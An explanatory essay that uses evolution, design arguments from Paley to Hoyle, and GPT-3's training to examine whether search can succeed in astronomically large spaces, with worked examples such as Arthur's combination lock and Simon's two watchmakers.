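# Can search succeed in an astronomically large space? The evidence from evolution and human intelligence, and the dispute over gradient descent

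## The argument from the size of the space, and the reply to it

A search space is the set of all candidates that a search could return, such as every protein of a certain length or every setting of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Such spaces grow exponentially with the length of the candidate, and most of the interesting ones are far too large for any process to check every candidate. Biologists have argued for decades over whether a process without foresight can still find something good in them, and the same question now comes up about the training of neural networks. Doubters usually rely on a counting argument, concluding that a search will not find a good candidate because good candidates make up such a small share of the space. The usual reply is that evolution did find good candidates in a space of that kind, and that human minds do so too.

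Counting arguments resemble William Paley's watch argument and Fred Hoyle's argument about a tornado in a junkyard, but they use numbers, so we can check what those numbers imply.

### Three steps and a hidden premise

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges breaks the argument into three steps. The first is to count the possible states of something, such as the sequences of a protein. The second is to argue that only a vanishingly small fraction of those states work. The third is to conclude that finding a working one at random is basically impossible.

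A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, and their order determines how the chain folds and what it can do. A chain of 300 amino acids has 20 options at each position, which makes 20^300 possible chains, or roughly 10^390. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so there are about 10^310 such chains for every atom. Creationists often use this example, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* notes. But *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* gives the same figure in a practical account of how to improve proteins, so we can't conclude much from the number alone about whether search can succeed.

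*Giving Up Darwin* (Gelernter, 2019) fills in all three steps. Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, uses chains of 150 links, of which there are 20^150, or about 10^195. From experiments by the biologist Douglas Axe, he takes the estimate that about 1 chain in 10^77 folds into a stable, usable shape. Perhaps 10^40 bacteria have ever lived, and he generously allows each of them one mutation, which makes 10^40 tries. Multiplying the tries by the chance of success gives 1 in 10^37, and Gelernter concludes that blind Darwinian chance would not have produced even one promising mutation in the history of life.

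The multiplication is correct for a search in which every try is an independent draw from the whole space. If a share p of the candidates is good, then n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and when np is tiny the chance of any hit is about np. A local search, which makes small changes to a candidate it already has, has a different chance of success at each try, q. The value of q depends on how the good candidates lie relative to one another, so the size of the space alone doesn't determine it.

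For example, suppose that 100 of the million six-digit codes open a lock, so that p is 1 in 10,000. Each code has 54 neighbours that differ from it in one digit. If the working codes form a chain, each one digit away from the next, someone who has one of them needs at most 54 tries to find another. If they are scattered at random, a working code has on average 0.005 working neighbours, so the same person will almost certainly not find another by changing one digit. The size of the space and the share of working codes are the same in both cases.

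Gelernter states this premise outright: "Make random changes to a random sequence and you get another random sequence." He defends it by arguing that mutations to a working gene will almost certainly make it worse long before they make it better, so new genes must come from stretches of DNA that do nothing, where mutations can pile up harmlessly and without guidance. His whole argument depends on this biological claim. If working proteins can change into other working proteins by small steps, the figure of 1 in 10^77 does not measure how hard it was for evolution to find new ones.

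### Words that turn into other words

The best-known reply is half a century older than Gelernter's essay. In 1969 Salisbury argued in *Nature* that natural selection conflicts with the uniqueness of the gene, because there are so many more possible sequences than proteins that could ever have existed on Earth that mutation would almost never produce anything useful for selection to act on. The evolutionary biologist Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, answered him with a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word along the way must mean something. For example, WORD becomes WORE, then GORE, GONE and GENE. The words stand for proteins and the letters for amino acids. The rule that every word must mean something reflects the fact that selection usually removes a broken protein before a second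 mutation can repair it.

Maynard Smith then gave the condition for proteins to evolve this way. Let N be the number of proteins one mutation away from a working protein, and f the fraction of those that are at least as good in some environment. Evolution can proceed if fN > 1, that is, if a working protein has on average more than one usable neighbour. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours by single substitution (19 alternatives at each of 100 places), but because of the genetic code a single mutation can reach only about 1,000 of them, so f must exceed roughly 1 in 1,000. This condition applies only to the neighbours of working proteins, so it can hold even if the fraction across the whole space is much lower, as Maynard Smith thought it probably was.

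He more or less accepts the first two steps of the counting argument and rejects only the last. Some biologists concede less. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* dismisses 20^100 and similar numbers as "straw men" because many different sequences can do useful work. But *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes natural proteins as a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, most of which do not fold stably. A reply that concedes that solutions are rare is safer, because it holds whichever paper is right.

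Maynard Smith's reply does not explain the origin of the first working proteins, when there was no working neighbour to start from. He set that aside as a quite different problem. He also did not claim to know whether all existing proteins belong to one connected network. His analogy can fail too, because long English words, as he pointed out, form small groups cut off from one another by nonsense. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether proteins behave like four-letter words or eight-letter ones. His evidence was that many of the substitutions then on record seemed neutral or nearly so.

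In July 2019, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *On two blog posts of Jerry Coyne* that Gelernter's essay ignores intermediate numbers of mutations. He asks how hard it is to change five amino acids in an existing protein and get a usefully different one. Aaronson says that Gelernter asserts there is no path through the space because he cannot see one, and that people have made the same mistake about computational problems that later turned out to have fast algorithms. A commenter under the post, who had worked on directed evolution (the breeding of proteins in the laboratory), reported that screening 1,000 to 10,000 random mutants is usually enough to find an improved one. The comment is anonymous and concerns improving a function that a protein already has, but if it is even roughly correct, modifying a working gene is far less hopeless than Gelernter describes.

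### How selection and gradient descent move through a space

Natural selection acts on populations whose members copy themselves imperfectly. A copying error, or mutation, alters an organism's DNA, and its offspring inherit the change. If carriers leave more offspring than the rest, the mutation spreads. Gelernter, who accepts this much, gives the example of a sheep born with extra-warm wool, which is more likely than other sheep to survive a Scottish winter and breed. Suppose, for illustration, that one sheep in 1,000 has the warm wool, lambs take after their parents, and carriers leave 10% more surviving lambs. The ratio of carriers to others then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and carriers become the majority after about 73 generations. By then, a further useful mutation is as likely to occur in a sheep with warm wool as in one without. Cumulative selection is selection that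 keeps partial successes and builds on them in this way.

Biologists picture the process on a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every genotype (an organism's full set of gene versions) and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012) traces the image to a 1932 paper by the geneticist Sewall Wright, who put the number of possible gene combinations at about 10^1000. L genes with two versions each give 2^L genotypes, but each genotype has only L neighbours, and a population needs to sample only those. Where mutations are rare and selection is strong, the population follows what *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* calls accessible paths, along which fitness never falls. Each path ends on a peak, a genotype that no single mutation improves. The peak may be a low one,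 and as *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* explains, a population can stay trapped there when a valley of less fit genotypes separates it from a higher peak.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the program's outputs are. Training computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it would rise or fall as each parameter changes, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a program with one parameter, w, multiplies its input by w and should turn 2 into 6. Its loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. Because the slope is negative, w should increase. With a step size of 0.1, it rises by 1.6 to 2.6, and the loss drops to 0.64. The slope there is −3.2,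 so the next step takes w to 2.92 and the loss falls below 0.03. Further steps bring w closer to 3, the correct value, without searching through the alternatives.

Gradient descent searches a corresponding loss landscape, which has a height for every setting of the parameters, and it moves down instead of up. An important difference from biological evolution is that gradient descent calculates the slope at its current point, whereas mutation produces changes blindly and selection acts only on the results.

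### A network with 175 billion parameters

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text. At 16 bits each, the parameters take 175 billion × 16 = 2.8 × 10^12 bits to write down, so there are 2^(2.8 × 10^12) possible settings, or about 10^(843 billion). Written out in full at 3,000 digits a page, that number would fill about 280 million pages, while the number of possible 300-link proteins fits into a few lines.

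A 2021 post on an internet forum used the model to argue against intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. The post gave the size of the space as 175,000,000,000^16, or about 10^180, and pointed out that this exceeds 10^150. That threshold comes from the design theorist William Dembski, who treats events less probable than 1 in 10^150 as beyond the reach of chance. The post's expression reverses the base and exponent. Each parameter can take 2^16 = 65,536 values, so the total is 65,536 multiplied by itself 175 billion times. (Three on-off switches, for example, have 2^3 = 8 possible settings.) The correct total is vastly larger than the post's figure, which strengthens its case.

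The rest of the counting argument applies to GPT-3 just as it does to proteins. Good parameter settings are rare, or at least a network with random parameters produces nothing useful; Gyges describes the output as silence or white noise. The argument's third step implies that training should have failed. But Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion word fragments, 3.2 million at a time, for about 94,000 parameter updates, and the resulting program wrote news articles that human readers found hard to tell from real ones.

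GPT-3 has an advantage over evolution as a counterexample because nobody doubts how OpenAI made it, whereas somebody who doubts that natural selection built the eye will not accept the eye as proof that search works. A defender of design can fairly answer that engineers contributed plenty of intelligence by choosing the network, the loss and the text. But the counting argument depends only on the size of the space and the rarity of good candidates, and both were present here. The example does not show that proteins are easy to search. That would require a fitness landscape that a process with no access to slopes can climb, and GPT-3 is not evidence about this either way.

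### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Disputes about large spaces tend to run together three claims:

- Some search has succeeded in an astronomically large space.
- A given method will succeed on a given problem.
- What a search finds is what the searcher wanted.

If evolution produced working proteins and brains through mutation and selection, then at least one search has succeeded in an astronomically large space. One such case is enough to show that the size of the space and the rarity of solutions do not by themselves rule out success.

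Predicting that a particular method will solve a particular problem also requires knowing that good candidates for that problem have good neighbours, that the search starts somewhere it can improve on, and that it gets enough tries. Evolution's record supplies none of this for a new problem, and it is surprisingly unhelpful even within biology. Although Aaronson scorns Gelernter's proof, he agrees in the comments under his post that there is not yet a deep principle for predicting how long selection should need to evolve a given function. Often one can only infer from the fossil record that the time available must have been enough.

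Evolution had no searcher with a goal, and selection kept whatever left more descendants. Drawing a lesson from it for engineers, or for the dispute over counting arguments about the goals of AI systems, requires a premise about how closely the score that drives a search matches what people want. For GPT-3, the score was accuracy at predicting text. Brown and colleagues hoped for general skill at language tasks, and they got a good deal of it. Shown a few examples first, the model correctly answered 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in the TriviaQA test, though it still struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

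## The watchmaker argument and its critics

Long before anyone could count proteins, people argued that living things are too intricate to have arisen by accident. The best-known version is in *Natural Theology* (1802), in which the English clergyman William Paley tried to prove the existence of God from the structure of plants and animals. Paley does no arithmetic, but he reasons from how few arrangements of matter do anything useful. He also rejects a theory close to natural selection.

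### Paley's watch

Paley, in *On The Teleological Argument* (a reprint of the book's opening chapters), imagines finding a stone while crossing a heath. If asked how it got there, he could answer that for all he knew it had lain there for ever. That answer would not do for a watch, because its parts work together for a purpose. A coiled spring drives it, a chain and wheels carry the motion to the pointer, and the sizes of the wheels make the pointer turn at an even pace. The materials also suit their jobs. The wheels are brass, which does not rust, and the cover is glass only where the owner has to see in. Paley concludes that the watch must have had a maker who understood its construction and designed its use.

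He supports this by arguing that if the parts had another shape, size or order, the watch would either not move at all or move in a way that didn't tell the time. In terms of a search space, very few arrangements of the parts keep time, and most changes to a working watch ruin it. Paley then argues that nature shows the same signs of contrivance to a far greater degree. An eye, like a telescope, bends light through a lens to form an image, and a fish's lens is rounder than a land animal's, as the optics of water require.

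Paley answers eight objections to the inference from the watch. Several concern the finder's ignorance. Paley argues that someone who has never seen a watchmaker at work can still tell that somebody made this watch, just as people recognise the skill in ancient works of art whose methods nobody remembers. He thinks the inference also holds if the watch sometimes goes wrong or has parts whose use nobody can work out. Other objections propose a different cause. Paley thinks nobody in his senses would accept the explanation that the metal had to take some form and happened to take this one. He replies to those who credit a "principle of order" that nobody has ever known one to make a watch. He also rejects the laws of metal as an explanation, on the grounds that a law is only the way in which some agent acts and so cannot replace the agent.

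Paley then supposes that the watch contains moulds, lathes and files with which it makes another watch. He says the finder should admire the maker even more. The old watch produces the new one only in the sense that a stream grinds corn, and nobody would conclude that the stream built the mill. Adding more ancestors doesn't explain the design, just as adding links doesn't let a chain hang without support. He allows one exception. If there were less to explain the further back one went, a long enough series might leave nothing to explain. He thinks his watches don't meet this condition, because each makes another "like itself" and the earliest needs as much explaining as the latest. If the copies varied a little and the better timekeepers left more copies, the earliest watch could be far simpler than the latest, and his exception would apply.

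In a later chapter, Paley discusses the idea that every possible kind of creature arose at some point over infinite ages, that the badly formed ones died out, and that today's plants and animals are those that survived. He objects that nobody sees such experiments happening. He also points out that many creatures that could live do not exist, such as nations of people with one eye or no fingernails, and that real species fall into regular classes, which the idea does not explain.

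These are good objections to a search that tries everything. But a local search that started from a few ancestors would leave most viable creatures untried, and its products would fall into families because they share ancestors. The same facts fit evolution by small steps quite well. Paley remarks, "We may modify any one species many different ways, all consistent with life". If he is right, organisms have many working neighbours and his watch does not, which is the difference that matters most to a local search.

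### Hume's objections

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already criticised the design argument in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. He died in 1776, and according to Hume Texts Online his nephew had the book published in 1779, 23 years before Paley's appeared. One speaker, Cleanthes, argues that the world resembles a great machine. Since like effects have like causes, he says, something like a human mind must have made it. Another speaker, Philo, disputes nearly every part of this argument.

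Hume's Philo thinks the analogy is weak. He agrees that anyone who sees a house can infer a builder, because people have often seen builders produce houses. But the less alike two cases are, the less one can conclude from one about the other. If blood circulates in frogs, it probably circulates in people too, but those who then inferred that sap circulates in plants were wrong. There is also only one universe, and nobody has any experience of how universes begin. Cleanthes replies that a quibbler could deny the earth's motion on the same grounds, since nobody has seen other earths move. Philo answers that astronomers have seen other earths move, because the moon and the planets are other earths. He later adds that the world looks more like an animal or a vegetable than a machine, and that animals and vegetables come from reproduction rather than a workshop.

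Hume has Philo argue that even if the analogy held, it would not lead to the God Cleanthes believes in. A finite effect does not require an infinite cause, and since many people usually work together on a house or a ship, several gods might have made the world. For all anyone can tell, Philo says, this world is the first crude attempt of "some infant deity" who later abandoned it. He adds that a fine ship may come from a stupid carpenter who copied a design that others had improved over centuries of trials and mistakes. Worlds might have a similar history, with many botched ones before this one. The ship example implies that human design is also partly a cumulative search, and that we cannot tell from a finished object how much foresight went into it.

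Philo finally suggests that order might arise without a mind. Hume has him adapt a theory of the Greek philosopher Epicurus. A finite number of particles can take only a finite number of arrangements, so in endless time they will go through all of them. Most are chaotic and dissolve at once, but an arrangement that happens to maintain itself will last, and its parts will necessarily look well adjusted to one another. Cleanthes objects that animals have much more than they need to survive. Two eyes and two ears are not strictly necessary, and humanity would not have died out without horses or camels. Philo admits that his theory is "incomplete and imperfect", though he thinks the same of every rival.

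The theory contains a form of selection, because unstable arrangements disappear. But when an arrangement falls apart, its matter goes back to moving more or less at random, and later arrangements inherit none of its partial success. The search is in effect drawing from the whole space, so the counting argument applies unless time is unlimited, as Philo supposes. The earth has existed for only about 10^17 seconds, far too short for the roughly 10^390 draws needed to hit one particular protein of 300 amino acids.

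### An analogy or the best explanation

Whether each of these objections also damages Paley's argument depends on what kind of argument it is. If he was arguing from analogy, he reasoned that organisms resemble watches, that watches have makers, and that organisms therefore probably have a maker too. That conclusion is only as strong as the resemblance. If he was making an inference to the best explanation, he compared the available hypotheses and accepted the one that best accounts for what we see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* lists Paley's argument separately from the simple analogy, and the University of Notre Dame course notes *The design argument* treat it as an inference to the best explanation.

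Paley's text supports both readings. His claim that the finder need never have seen a watchmaker suggests he is looking for the best explanation. But when he rules out chance, he appeals to what chance has produced in the past: "a wen, a wart, a mole, a pimple, but never an eye". This is an argument from past cases, so Hume's complaints about such arguments apply to it.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science at the University of Wisconsin, reads Paley's argument as an inference to the best explanation. In *demsbkis refutation of humes criticism*, Piippo (2009) quotes Sober's conclusion that Hume's criticisms are powerful against an analogy but "entirely lose their bite" against this version. Hume demands past cases, for example, but Sober replies, according to Piippo, that scientists can conclude a meteorite strike caused a mass extinction even though nobody has ever witnessed one do so.

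Sober states the argument in terms of likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that an observation would have if the hypothesis were true. An organism's working eye favours design over chance if the eye would be more probable given design than given chance. For example, suppose Alice buys one of the million tickets in a raffle and wins. Her win had a probability of 1 in a million if the draw was fair and 1 if the organiser rigged it for her, so it favours rigging for Alice over a fair draw by a factor of a million. It doesn't follow that the organiser probably cheated, because such cheating may be rare and a fair draw also produces a winner.

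Sober accepts that P(O | chance) is very low for an eye. His objection, as quoted in *The “Achilles' Heel” of the Design Argument?* (2006) on the blog Exile from Groggs, is that the design hypothesis gives the observation a probability only when one adds further assumptions about the designer. In the raffle, we cannot say how probable Alice's win was if somebody rigged it until we know whom the cheat wanted to help. If every ticket holder was equally likely to be the favourite, the probability is again 1 in a million, and her win is no evidence of cheating. Similarly, P(O | design) depends on whether the designer wanted animals to see and was able to give them eyes of this kind.

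Hume's objections therefore differ in force under the two readings. The weakness of the resemblance and the lack of other universes count against the analogy but have little direct force against the likelihood version. His doubts about whether the designer is perfect or single don't refute an inference to some kind of designer, and Cleanthes is content with that conclusion. But they are more serious for the likelihood version, because someone who knows nothing about the designer cannot work out what it would make. Hume's point about experience partly applies here, since people know from experience what watchmakers want but have no comparable knowledge about makers of worlds. The suggestion that order could arise without a mind matters most under Sober's reading, because one cannot identify the best explanation without knowing the alternatives.

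### Darwin's third option

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that he could not imagine being an atheist before 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Many philosophers think Hume had already refuted the design argument. *Hume and the Argument for Biological Design* distinguishes the time when educated opinion turned against the argument from the time when someone showed it was fatally flawed. Paley's success shows that Hume did not change educated opinion. Whether Hume exposed a fatal flaw depends on how he is read. He considerably weakened the analogy, but his alternative to design was a random search that needed infinite time.

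Darwin gave biologists a much better alternative in natural selection. Chance still supplies the mutations, but selection is, in Dawkins's words, "the very opposite of random". Design is therefore no longer the only serious candidate when P(O | chance) is low. Similarly, if Alice turned out to have bought half the raffle tickets, she would have a 1/2 chance of winning without cheating, and her win would favour rigging over an honest draw by a factor of only two.

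Darwin found Paley's argument conclusive as a young man. The discovery of natural selection did not make an eye any more likely to arise by chance, but Darwin wrote in his autobiography that the argument fails now that natural selection is known, and that the hinge of a shell no longer proves an intelligent maker as the hinge of a door does.

### Hoyle's junkyard and Dawkins's two answers

In the early 1980s, the astronomer Fred Hoyle presented a numerical version of the old argument. He compared the chance that higher forms of life had emerged by accident with the chance that a tornado sweeping through a junkyard would assemble a Boeing 747. He and the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe supposed that life needs about 2,000 enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) and that a random trial has a 1 in 10^20 chance of producing each one. The chance of getting all of them in one trial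 is then 1 in (10^20)^2000, or 1 in 10^40,000.

The multiplication is correct if all 2,000 enzymes have to appear together. A tornado has to build the whole aircraft at once, because a junkyard cannot keep or copy a half-finished wing. Dawkins's main answer to such arguments is that evolution works by cumulative selection, which he illustrated with a program that breeds a line of Shakespeare from random letters. Organisms with fewer or cruder enzymes can survive and leave offspring with more or better ones, so the 2,000 need not have appeared together.

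This answer does not explain how selection started. Selection needs something that copies itself, and Dawkins accepts that at least one lucky event must have come first. *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, an unpublished response by the philosopher Dallas Willard, includes Dawkins's discussion of how much luck a theory may assume. Dawkins supposes that the universe has 10^20 (100 billion billion) planets on which life might arise. If life began on only one of them, a theory may assume that the chance of life starting was as low as 1 in 10^20 per planet, because about one success would then be expected. Hoyle's figure would require far more luck than this. Dawkins therefore needs a first copier much simpler than a cell with 2,000 enzymes, and he considers a proposal that it was a mineral crystal in clay. He describes his own story about clay as speculation, so he has shown little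 more than that such a start is possible.

Dawkins also argues that a designer would need explaining. Any God who could design the machinery by which DNA and proteins copy themselves must be at least as complex as that machinery, he says, so appealing to God leaves the origin of complexity unexplained. Willard replies that every explanation stops somewhere, including Dawkins's. He adds that we know DNA depends on earlier things, whereas God by definition does not.

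Willard is right that an explanation can be good even if it leaves its starting point unexplained. An archaeologist who finds a stone axe can infer a toolmaker without knowing where toolmakers came from. So Dawkins has not refuted the inference to a designer. But his answer counts against the claim that design fully explains how organised complexity arises, unless those who make that claim can explain why the designer is an exception.

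### The order that evolution needs

Willard's main objection is that evolution cannot explain all order, because it always requires some order to begin with. Selection can act only if there are already things that copy themselves and an environment that treats them in a regular way. Dawkins says that when waves sort pebbles by size on a beach, a little order comes out of disorder. Willard replies that this order did not come from disorder, since the waves and pebbles follow physical laws throughout. He grants for the sake of argument that natural selection produced all complex organisms from simpler ones, but says that practically nothing follows about whether a cosmic mind exists. He thinks design arguments should start from order in general, of which eyes are only one striking example.

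The part about evolution seems correct, and it applies to local search in general, which depends on good neighbours but does not create them. Explaining an eye by selection assumes a world in which small changes to light-sensitive organs often leave them working. But getting from this order to a mind takes a further argument. Willard argues that people have vast experience of order entering the world from minds, as with locomotives and bridges, and none of order coming from complete disorder. This reasoning from past cases again invites Hume's objection that nobody has experience of how worlds begin. Philo had also suggested that matter might contain a source of order in itself. Willard concedes that the step from bridges to solar systems is a major one, and accepts Philo's closing formula that the cause of order probably bears "some remote analogy to human intelligence".

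On this view, design and evolution are compatible, because a God could have set up the laws and the first organisms and left the rest to selection. A clergyman wrote to Darwin that this was just as noble an idea of God as a separate act of creation for each species, and Darwin mentioned the letter in later editions of the *Origin*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an argument from guided evolution among the classical design arguments. *The Design Argument* (Sober, 2018) examines both the argument from the complex features of organisms and the argument from fine-tuning, which starts from the fact that life could not exist if the constants of physics were more than a little different. Natural selection challenges only the first argument, because it takes the laws and constants of physics as given.

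Somebody who accepts a divine lawgiver can therefore also accept that blind search works in very large spaces. The dispute that matters for search is whether mutation and selection, given the laws and a first organism, are enough to produce a particular result such as an eye. Dawkins argues that a continuous series of slightly different forms must connect the human eye to no eye at all, provided the series contains enough forms, perhaps a hundred million. Willard objects that Dawkins has only imagined such a series and has not found one, and he insists that "could have evolved" does not mean "did evolve". But he also says that he sees no convincing way to show that the eye could not have evolved.

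Neither of them has settled the matter, because the existence of a third option does not show that it is sufficient in a given case. If Alice had bought ten tickets instead of half a million, her chance of winning would have been 1 in 100,000, and the possibility of buying extra tickets would do little to explain her win. For the eye, one would have to know how many steps the change requires, whether each step is at least as good as the one before, and how often the necessary mutations occur. Dawkins says that "geological time is awfully long", but whether it was long enough depends on these facts.

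## How much step-by-step selection shortens a search, and where the gain comes from

Dawkins gave a simple example of how much time cumulative selection can save. His program starts with random letters and aims at "Methinks it is like a weasel", a line from *Hamlet*. In each generation, it copies the current string many times with occasional random errors, and the copy closest to the target becomes the parent of the next generation. The program reaches the target quickly, whereas a program that typed random strings until one matched would in practice never finish. Dawkins did not show, however, that geological time was long enough for an eye to evolve.

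### A lock that keeps correct letters

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, calculates how much step-by-step selection shortens the search. Arthur replaces the breeding with a combination lock, which makes the arithmetic easy. The lock has 23 wheels, each showing any letter from A to Z, and it opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL.

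Someone who spins all the wheels at every try has a 1 in 26 chance of getting each letter right, so getting them all right at once takes an average of 26^23 tries, or about 3.5 × 10^32. At one try a second, that is about 10^25 years, roughly a million billion times the age of the universe.

Now suppose that a wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, but the letters have to come right in order from left to right. The first wheel takes 26 spins on average. There is a 1 in 26 chance that the second wheel shows its right letter on that same spin and needs no more. Otherwise it takes another 26 spins on average, so overall it adds an average of 26 × 25/26 = 25 spins. Each later wheel also adds 25, so the total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 spins, or just under ten minutes.

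If the wheels can come right in any order, the search is faster still, because every spin is a chance to fix any of the missing letters. With d letters missing, the wait for the next one is about 26/d spins. Adding up these waits gives 26 × (1/23 + 1/22 + ... + 1/2 + 1), or 97 spins. This sum is slightly rough, and the exact average is about 96. The last letter takes more than a quarter of that time.

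For a phrase of L letters from an alphabet of b letters, the average search times, in spins, are b^L for random guessing, bL − (L − 1) for letters in a fixed order, and about b(ln L + 0.58) for letters in any order. Doubling the length of the phrase squares the time for random guessing, roughly doubles it for a fixed order, and adds about 18 spins for any order if the alphabet has 26 letters. Arthur treats the fixed order as the worst case for cumulative selection, with a single workable path to the target, and thinks most real cases lie between his fixed-order and any-order formulas.

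The mathematician Herbert Wilf and the population geneticist Warren Ewens had already proved a similar result about genes in *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010). They were replying to the claim that improving L genes takes about K^L rounds of mutation if each gene has a 1 in K chance of improving in each round. That would be true only if a species had to improve all its genes in the same round. Once a better gene for the eye has spread through a population, the population keeps it while a better gene for the liver spreads, so the average number of rounds is only about K log L, where log is the natural logarithm.

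They illustrate this with 20,000 genes. In a population with a million births a year, they estimate that each gene undergoes about 250 new mutations a year and guess that 1 in 10,000 of these is an improvement. Each gene therefore has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving in a given year. Improving all of them in the same round would take 40^20,000 rounds, which is about 10^32,041 (the paper misprints this as 10^34,040). Keeping each improvement reduces the number to about 390, or 414 if the smaller terms of their formula are included.

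If we took this literally, a species could improve every one of its genes in about four centuries, which is far too fast. The model leaves out the many generations that a good mutation needs to spread, and Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that some good mutations disappear by chance. So we can use their result to see how the time grows with the number of genes, but not to estimate how long any actual evolution took.

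A large population can't make up for a lack of cumulative selection. Arthur calculates that if a billion individuals make a billion random guesses each, their 10^18 guesses are only enough to find a phrase of about 12 letters. Each further letter requires 26 times as many individuals. With cumulative selection, Arthur's lock opens within minutes without any population.

Selection alone isn't enough. A stack of finer and finer sieves selects the smallest stones from a load of gravel, but it never produces a stone that wasn't in the load. Arthur therefore requires three things for cumulative selection: features that vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and, unlike in random guessing, enough memory that each new state resembles the one before.

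The search is far slower if the lock's memory is unreliable. In a worn version of the lock whose wheels can come right in any order, each correct wheel has a 10% chance at every try of slipping to a random letter. A wrong wheel comes right with probability 1/26 per try, while a right one goes wrong with probability 1/10 × 25/26, which is 2.5 times as high. In the long run, each wheel is right 2/7 of the time. All 23 are right at once about (2/7)^23 of the time, or once in 3 × 10^12 tries, so the search takes about 100,000 years instead of a minute and a half.

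### When letters count only in combination

All these calculations assume that each correct letter earns its own reward, whatever the other letters are. Herbert Simon showed why this assumption matters in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using the example of a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will on average have to go through half of the 100^10 possibilities, or fifty billion billion. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each and 500 in total. The search space is the same size in both cases, but the second search is shorter because the clicks reveal when a combination is partly correct.

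Suppose we remove the clicks from Arthur's lock, so that nothing happens until all 23 letters are right. A string with 22 correct letters then gets the same response as a string with none, so selection cannot favor it. Random guessing again takes 26^23 tries on average. A search that never repeats a guess takes half as many, and no search can do better, because each failure rules out only one string.

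In an intermediate case, the lock clicks only when a whole word is right. METHINKS has eight letters, so finding it takes 26^8 spins on average, or about 2 × 10^11. The shorter words are almost always found long before then, so they add practically nothing to the total.

| When the lock keeps letters | Average number of spins | Time at one spin a second |
|---|---|---|
| Only when all 23 are right | 3.5 × 10^32 | 10^25 years |
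| When a whole word is right | 2 × 10^11 | 6,600 years |
| One at a time, from left to right | 576 | just under 10 minutes |
| One at a time, in any order | about 96 | about a minute and a half |

The time therefore depends mostly on the largest group of letters that has to come right together, and much less on the length of the whole phrase. The most common complaint about the weasel program is that Dawkins built the answer into it. Arthur replies that nobody thinks evolution has a target, and that the model is only meant to show how long it would take to reach something as unlikely as an eye. A built-in answer also doesn't make a search fast by itself, since the silent lock has one too and searching for it is hopeless. The program's most generous assumption is that each letter can be scored separately.

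Living things don't generally work like that, because the effect of a mutation often depends on which other mutations are present. Biologists call this epistasis. Suppose a lock and its key evolve by small random changes. Once the key fits, a change to either one alone will probably stop it from fitting, even if the same change to both would make a better lock. A search that changes one thing at a time and never accepts a worse result would be stuck there. Biologists have to measure how common such traps are in real genes, because they can't work it out from Arthur's formulas.

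### Simon's two watchmakers

Simon also considered how a large object could come together if its parts are useless until they form a stable group. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers phone often, and each watchmaker has to put down his work to answer. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger group, and makes a watch from ten larger groups. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

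Suppose there is a 1% chance of a phone call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Hora must finish 111 groups for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he has a 90% chance of finishing each group without a call. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

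His estimate is about twice as high as it should be. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an MIT computer systems course, gives the exact calculation and credits it to his colleague Tom Leighton. Let S(k) be the average number of steps needed to have k parts in place. A watchmaker has to put together k − 1 parts and then add one more. Because 1% of attempts to add the last part fail and destroy everything, he has to go through this whole process 1/0.99 times on average. Therefore S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1)/0.99. Starting from S(0) = 0, this gives 1.01 steps for one part, 2.03 for two, about 10.6 for ten and 2,316,257 for 1,000. Hora needs 111 × 10.6, or about 1,174 steps, so he is 1,973 times as fast.

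Simon mistakenly counted only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts. Hora loses about five parts when the phone rings, but nine out of ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so the average is about 9.6. The mistake doesn't affect Simon's main point. Tempus's time still grows exponentially with the number of parts, while Hora's grows roughly in proportion to it.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With a 0.1% chance of a call per part, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. Stable groups therefore help a lot only when an unprotected assembly would almost never be finished without an interruption.

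Simon suggests that molecules, cells and organisms were able to evolve because stable intermediate forms existed at each stage. He warns against taking his numbers seriously for biology, where nobody knows the equivalent of the phone calls. He thinks the watch example understates the gain, because the parts always arrive in the right order. The safe example may overstate it, because every arrangement is equally probable. Hora planned his groups, but Simon's model doesn't need a planner, because parts may come together at random and the stable combinations last.

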